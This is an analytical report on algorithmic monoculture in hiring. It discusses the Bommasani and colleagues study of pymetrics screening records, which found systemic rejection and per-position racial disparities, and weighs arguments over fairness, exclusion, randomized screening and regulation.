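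Jo and colleagues advise evaluators to justify their choice of models, questions and null models, and to report whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable null models. For studying harm to individuals, the natural choice of models is the set of systems that the same person could turn to. A leaderboard of 451 models helps estimate difficulty, but no job applicant is assessed by all of them.

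### Building systems that fail separately

Firms with separate data could train separate models, but they often share a single dataset. Cohen and colleagues studied how independent models trained on the same dataset can be. They distinguish between cases where a model might fail a person because the sample was unrepresentative and cases where it might do so because of bad luck in the random choices made during training.

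Retraining on the same data can help people whom a model fails by chance. Cohen and colleagues prove this for learning methods whose prediction for a person rarely changes when the training sample changes but the random choices stay the same. Let ρ be the chance that the prediction changes, and let q be the chance that a single training run fails the person, where q is below one half. For at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of samples, the chance that k runs on the same sample all fail the person is at most (2q + √ρ)^k. With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and three runs, this bound is 0.027. Methods this stable need a lot of data, however, so Cohen and colleagues recommend dividing a larger dataset among the models unless stability is useful for its own sake.

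Retraining on a sample does not help a person if the sample contains nobody like her. Suppose that a group makes up one person in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 people will miss the group about 37% of the time, and every model trained on that sample may then reject the group's qualified members. A sample of about 4,600 people reduces the chance of missing the group to 1%. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues note that repeating only the later, task-specific training will not generally repair a blind spot in a shared foundation model.

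Using separate models can lower performance. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, found that spreading data over too many models left each one performing poorly. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly selected models.

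Hedden and Raghavan point out that firms could instead share an ensemble, a system that combines the judgments of several algorithms. In their simulations, a shared ensemble chose slightly better candidates than separate algorithms did, and both beat a single shared algorithm. But firms that share an ensemble also share its mistakes. If three firms each use an independent algorithm that wrongly rejects 20% of good candidates, all three firms reject 0.8% of good candidates. If the firms instead share a majority vote among the three algorithms, each firm wrongly rejects 10.4% of good candidates, but all three firms reject the same 10.4%.

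## Rejection by every employer and whether it is unjust

Simulations with language models can show how shared software might shut people out of work, but not whether it has. For their 2026 study, Bommasani and colleagues obtained real screening records for 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people sent to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. A single vendor, pymetrics, scored every application.

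### One set of games, many employers

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as trust, planning ability and willingness to take risks. Study co-author Sarah Bana explains in Smith's *Q&A* (2026) that one game has players pop balloons to gauge their risk tolerance. Twelve of the games were the same for every position. The company kept each person's results and reused them for any further application within 330 days.

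To screen applicants for a role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 of the client's current employees in that role from those of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". Positions attracted 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection.

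Forty-two of the models served more than one employer, and the few people who applied to two employers with the same model got the same score from both. Far more often, the employers used different models that scored the same stored results, and models that weigh those results in similar ways tend to reject the same people.

### How many people got no recommendation

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation for any of them, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. For every number of applications the researchers examined, systemic rejection was more common than it would be if the decisions were independent. They give the average rejection rate as 41.8% in one place and roughly 50% in another. This report estimates that, at those rates, independent decisions would leave between 3% and 6% of people with four applications without a recommendation, and no more than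 about 0.1% of those with ten.

About 84% of applicants applied only once through pymetrics, while 35,712 applied four times and only 522 applied ten times. The 10% of four-time applicants is therefore about 3,600 people, and the 4% of ten-time applicants is about 21. The study counts positions, not employers, so some of these people may have applied several times to one firm.

People also choose when to stop applying. Someone who finds a job after two applications never makes a fourth, so people who do are more likely to have been rejected before. That could push systemic rejection above the baseline even if the models had nothing in common. This objection is the report's own, but the researchers' simulation largely resolves it.

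Each model always gives the same score to the same game results, so pymetrics could compute how it would have scored people who never applied to the employer using it. Bommasani and colleagues drew 1,000 applicants at random and obtained scores from 495 models for 939 of them. Each of the 939 would have been recommended by at least 52 models.

Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also drew smaller sets of models for each person. They drew these from a pool of models that shared at least one applicant with the models the person actually faced. The pool averaged 145 models per person. It took 25 applications to bring the systemic rejection rate below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. The simulation fixes the number of applications in advance, so applicants stopping after a success cannot explain the difference.

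The risk of being rejected everywhere varies greatly from person to person. By this report's calculation, someone recommended by only 52 of the 495 models (about 11%) has about a 6% chance of being rejected by all 25 models in a random selection. The chance is practically zero for someone recommended by 58% of the models.

### Racial disparities that pooled figures hid

US regulators look for adverse impact, where a selection process passes one group at less than four-fifths the rate of the most successful group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9. But Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. The positions with adverse impact received about a quarter of Black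 applicants' applications. This doesn't show up in the pooled figures because higher rates in some positions offset lower rates in others.

### The comparison with invented applicants

Any large set of hiring decisions might show more systemic rejection than the baseline predicts. To check, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022), who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. About 76% of the applications got no callback. If the companies decided independently, 33% of applicants with four applications and 6.4% of those with ten would get no callbacks. The observed figures were 29% and 3.2%, and over the whole dataset the differences were no larger than chance would produce.

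The researchers conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to screening by a single provider. They write in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) that the contrast "suggests market concentration matters".

In this report's view, that conclusion is too strong. Kline and his colleagues made their invented applicants about equally appealing, apart from signals of traits such as race, sex and age. Real applicants differ in ability and experience, and competent employers will tend to reject the same weak candidates even if they judge independently. The experiment removed most of those differences, so its results would probably have been close to the baseline whether or not real applicants' rejections coincide.

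Differences between applicants could produce the pymetrics figures even if decisions were otherwise independent. Suppose that 12% of applicants have a 90% chance of rejection at each position and the rest have a 35% chance, for an average of about 42%. About 9% of people with four applications and 4% of people with ten would then get no recommendation. The assumed percentages are this report's own, chosen so that the results come close to the observed rates. The 12% might be poorly suited to most of the jobs, or they might be capable people who are bad at the games. A different vendor's test would probably help them only in the second case.

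Bommasani and colleagues could not tell these cases apart, because they had no measure of applicants' quality or of how well the models predict success at work. Bana told Smith that there is "no causal evidence in our paper". The data also came from only one vendor, whose games may not behave like software that reads CVs, and did not show who was hired.

A fairer comparison would follow real applicants to employers that use different vendors. The 330-day rule could provide another test. If the stored results cause the excess, a person's rejections should coincide less often when she has replayed the games between applications.

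### Exclusion from everything

Even proof that software makes rejections coincide would not settle whether this wrongs anyone. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) begin with the complaint that an algorithm rejected someone for an arbitrary reason. They call a reason arbitrary if it does not serve the employer's goals, as when a manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces. Such a rule is foolish, but they argue that it does not in itself wrong the applicants, because employers have no duty to pursue their own interests efficiently. Racial discrimination is wrong for reasons other than its failure to serve the employer's goals.

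Creel and Hellman think the scale of a rejection affects whether it is unjust. They use the term "algorithmic leviathan" for automated systems that make uniform judgments across much of a sector. Suppose a model learned to avoid graduates of a certain college because the few in its training data happened to be bad employees. If one employer uses the model, the college's other graduates lose one opportunity each, but if every employer uses it, they lose access to a whole field of work. Creel and Hellman hold that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Even an accurate rule may not have a good enough one, since its only justification is that it helps the employer.

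Creel and Hellman list several theories of justice that would support the claim that broad exclusion is a moral problem, but they do not argue for it at length. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) develop one of these theories in *Picking on the Same Person*, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's argument that people in a just society relate to one another as equals. Missing out on one job does not threaten that equality, but people need work, education and credit to take part in society as equals, and those who cannot get one of these anywhere may end up at the bottom of a social hierarchy. On this view, exclusion from every opportunity differs in kind from exclusion from one, which is why Bommasani and colleagues measure total failure. They also concede that exclusion from most opportunities may sometimes be enough to cause harm, and that some people must be rejected everywhere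 when applicants outnumber jobs.

The pymetrics results do not show the kind of exclusion that concerns Anderson. People whose four applications all failed could try other employers, and everyone in the simulation would have passed with at least one employer. The study also did not record who remained unemployed.

### If the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture increases exclusion, because it does not change the number of jobs. They add that even if every firm uses the same ranking, an applicant rejected by one firm may not be rejected by all, since the next firm may hire the runner-up.

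The point about runners-up applies to rankings but not to a fixed threshold like the one pymetrics used. If the threshold is 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.4 is still rejected after all the better candidates have found jobs. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if firms hired everyone above a threshold, separate algorithms would lead to more hires only because the example assumes more jobs. They are right about hiring, but a screening stage can let more people through without creating any jobs.

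They also consider whether monoculture would exclude the same people year after year, which is closer to Anderson's concern. They argue that any decent algorithm takes account of recent work and new qualifications, so its rankings will change. Separate algorithms can also exclude the same person repeatedly. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its first choice, then A and C get the jobs. If both rankings reverse the next year, B still has no job.

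The example is sound, but the pymetrics system was less responsive than the algorithms Hedden and Raghavan have in mind. It reused the same game results for 330 days, so nothing an applicant learned or achieved in that time could change the score a given model gave her.

The fixed-jobs argument also depends on people competing for the same places. Hedden and Raghavan apply it to hiring and, with some caution, to lending and college admissions, but leave medicine to future work. Patients, like users of voice assistants, are not competing, because one person's correct diagnosis does not prevent another's. Suppose that 1,000 people have cancer and a program misses 20% of cases. If they all get a second opinion from an equally accurate, independent program, about 40 will get two wrong answers. If they get it from the same program, 200 will. The extra 160 people go undiagnosed, and nobody else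 gets a diagnosis in their place.

### Leaving some of the choice to chance

Creel and her co-authors propose that firms add some randomness to their screening. Creel and Hellman point out that several models can be equally accurate overall but wrong about different people. In their example, ten of 1,000 applicants are the most qualified. One model recommends all ten except Juan, and another recommends all ten except Alice. If firms pick one of these models at random for each decision, they lose no accuracy, and neither Alice nor Juan is certain to be rejected by every firm.

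*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) bases a more general argument on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. Broome holds that a person's claim to a good doesn't disappear because someone else's claim is slightly stronger. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, one with a 51% chance of survival and the other with 49%. Always giving it to the first overrides the second patient's claim, whereas a lottery weighted by the strength of their claims gives both a chance.

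A weighted lottery could give a kidney to someone with a 1% chance of survival instead of someone with a 99% chance, which seems very unfair. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest a partial lottery, in which decision-makers accept the strongest candidates outright and choose at random only among those near the cutoff. In their simulations, each decision-maker accepted a quarter of candidates. With three or more decision-makers, lotteries that reduced the expected benefit to each by 2% cut systemic exclusion by more than 20%. They don't recommend lotteries for criminal justice, where defendants are not competing with one another.

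Hedden and Raghavan respond to an unpublished manuscript in which Creel defends randomized screening. By their account, Creel argues that people whom every firm screens out could reasonably reject the system if a cheap alternative would reduce exclusion rather than shift it to others. She holds that applicants have had a chance only if a human considers their application.

Randomized screening doesn't create jobs, however. If two firms each interview ten people and hire one, and both use the same ranking, they will interview the same ten people. If each firm instead draws ten names at random from the top 20, about 15 people will get at least one interview, but there will still be only two jobs.

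Hedden and Raghavan see little value in the extra interviews unless they change who gets hired, though they accept that an interview can provide practice and encouragement. They reject Creel's definition of a chance by comparing applicants to sports teams, since a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of winning the title when the season began. They also question Broome's view, suggesting that fairness may only require giving goods to the people with the strongest claims. Even if Broome is right, giving everyone some chance is not always fairer. If two candidates' fair chances are 90% and 10%, giving the job to the first is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

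The coin-toss objection is weak against a lottery in which people's chances roughly match the strength of their claims. The sports comparison is also less persuasive for pymetrics applicants, because a team starts each season with no losses, while these applicants carried the same game results into every application for most of a year.

Randomization also has a practical benefit, whichever side is right about fairness. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants past the software and see how they do. This would show whether the applicants the software normally rejects are less suitable, which the pymetrics study could not measure.

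### Who could see the problem, and who could fix it

The 2026 study recommends that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position. New York City's guidance on its 2021 law about hiring algorithms appears to let auditors pool a vendor's data from many employers. The study also recommends that government agencies look for systemic rejection, perhaps by using their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records. Discrimination law may not be enough, because the people affected need not share a protected trait such as race or sex. Finally, the study recommends that agencies monitor how much employers depend on the same algorithms.

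The fourth proposal is that legislators consider giving researchers a right of access to hiring data, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for data from large online platforms. pymetrics provided its data voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may discourage other vendors from doing the same.

The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the start of the rules for such systems to 2 December 2027. The study gives the old date, 2 August 2026.

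It is also hard to say who is responsible for systemic rejection, since each employer's decisions may be reasonable on their own. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that no single organisation causes outcome homogenization, and that one acting alone cannot always fix it. An employer that replaced its screening software would pay for the change, but much of the benefit would go to people it never hires. A vendor such as pymetrics can see more than any one employer, because it could follow a person's applications across all its clients. But it can't see outcomes at employers that use a competitor, and privacy rules may prevent anyone from linking the records.
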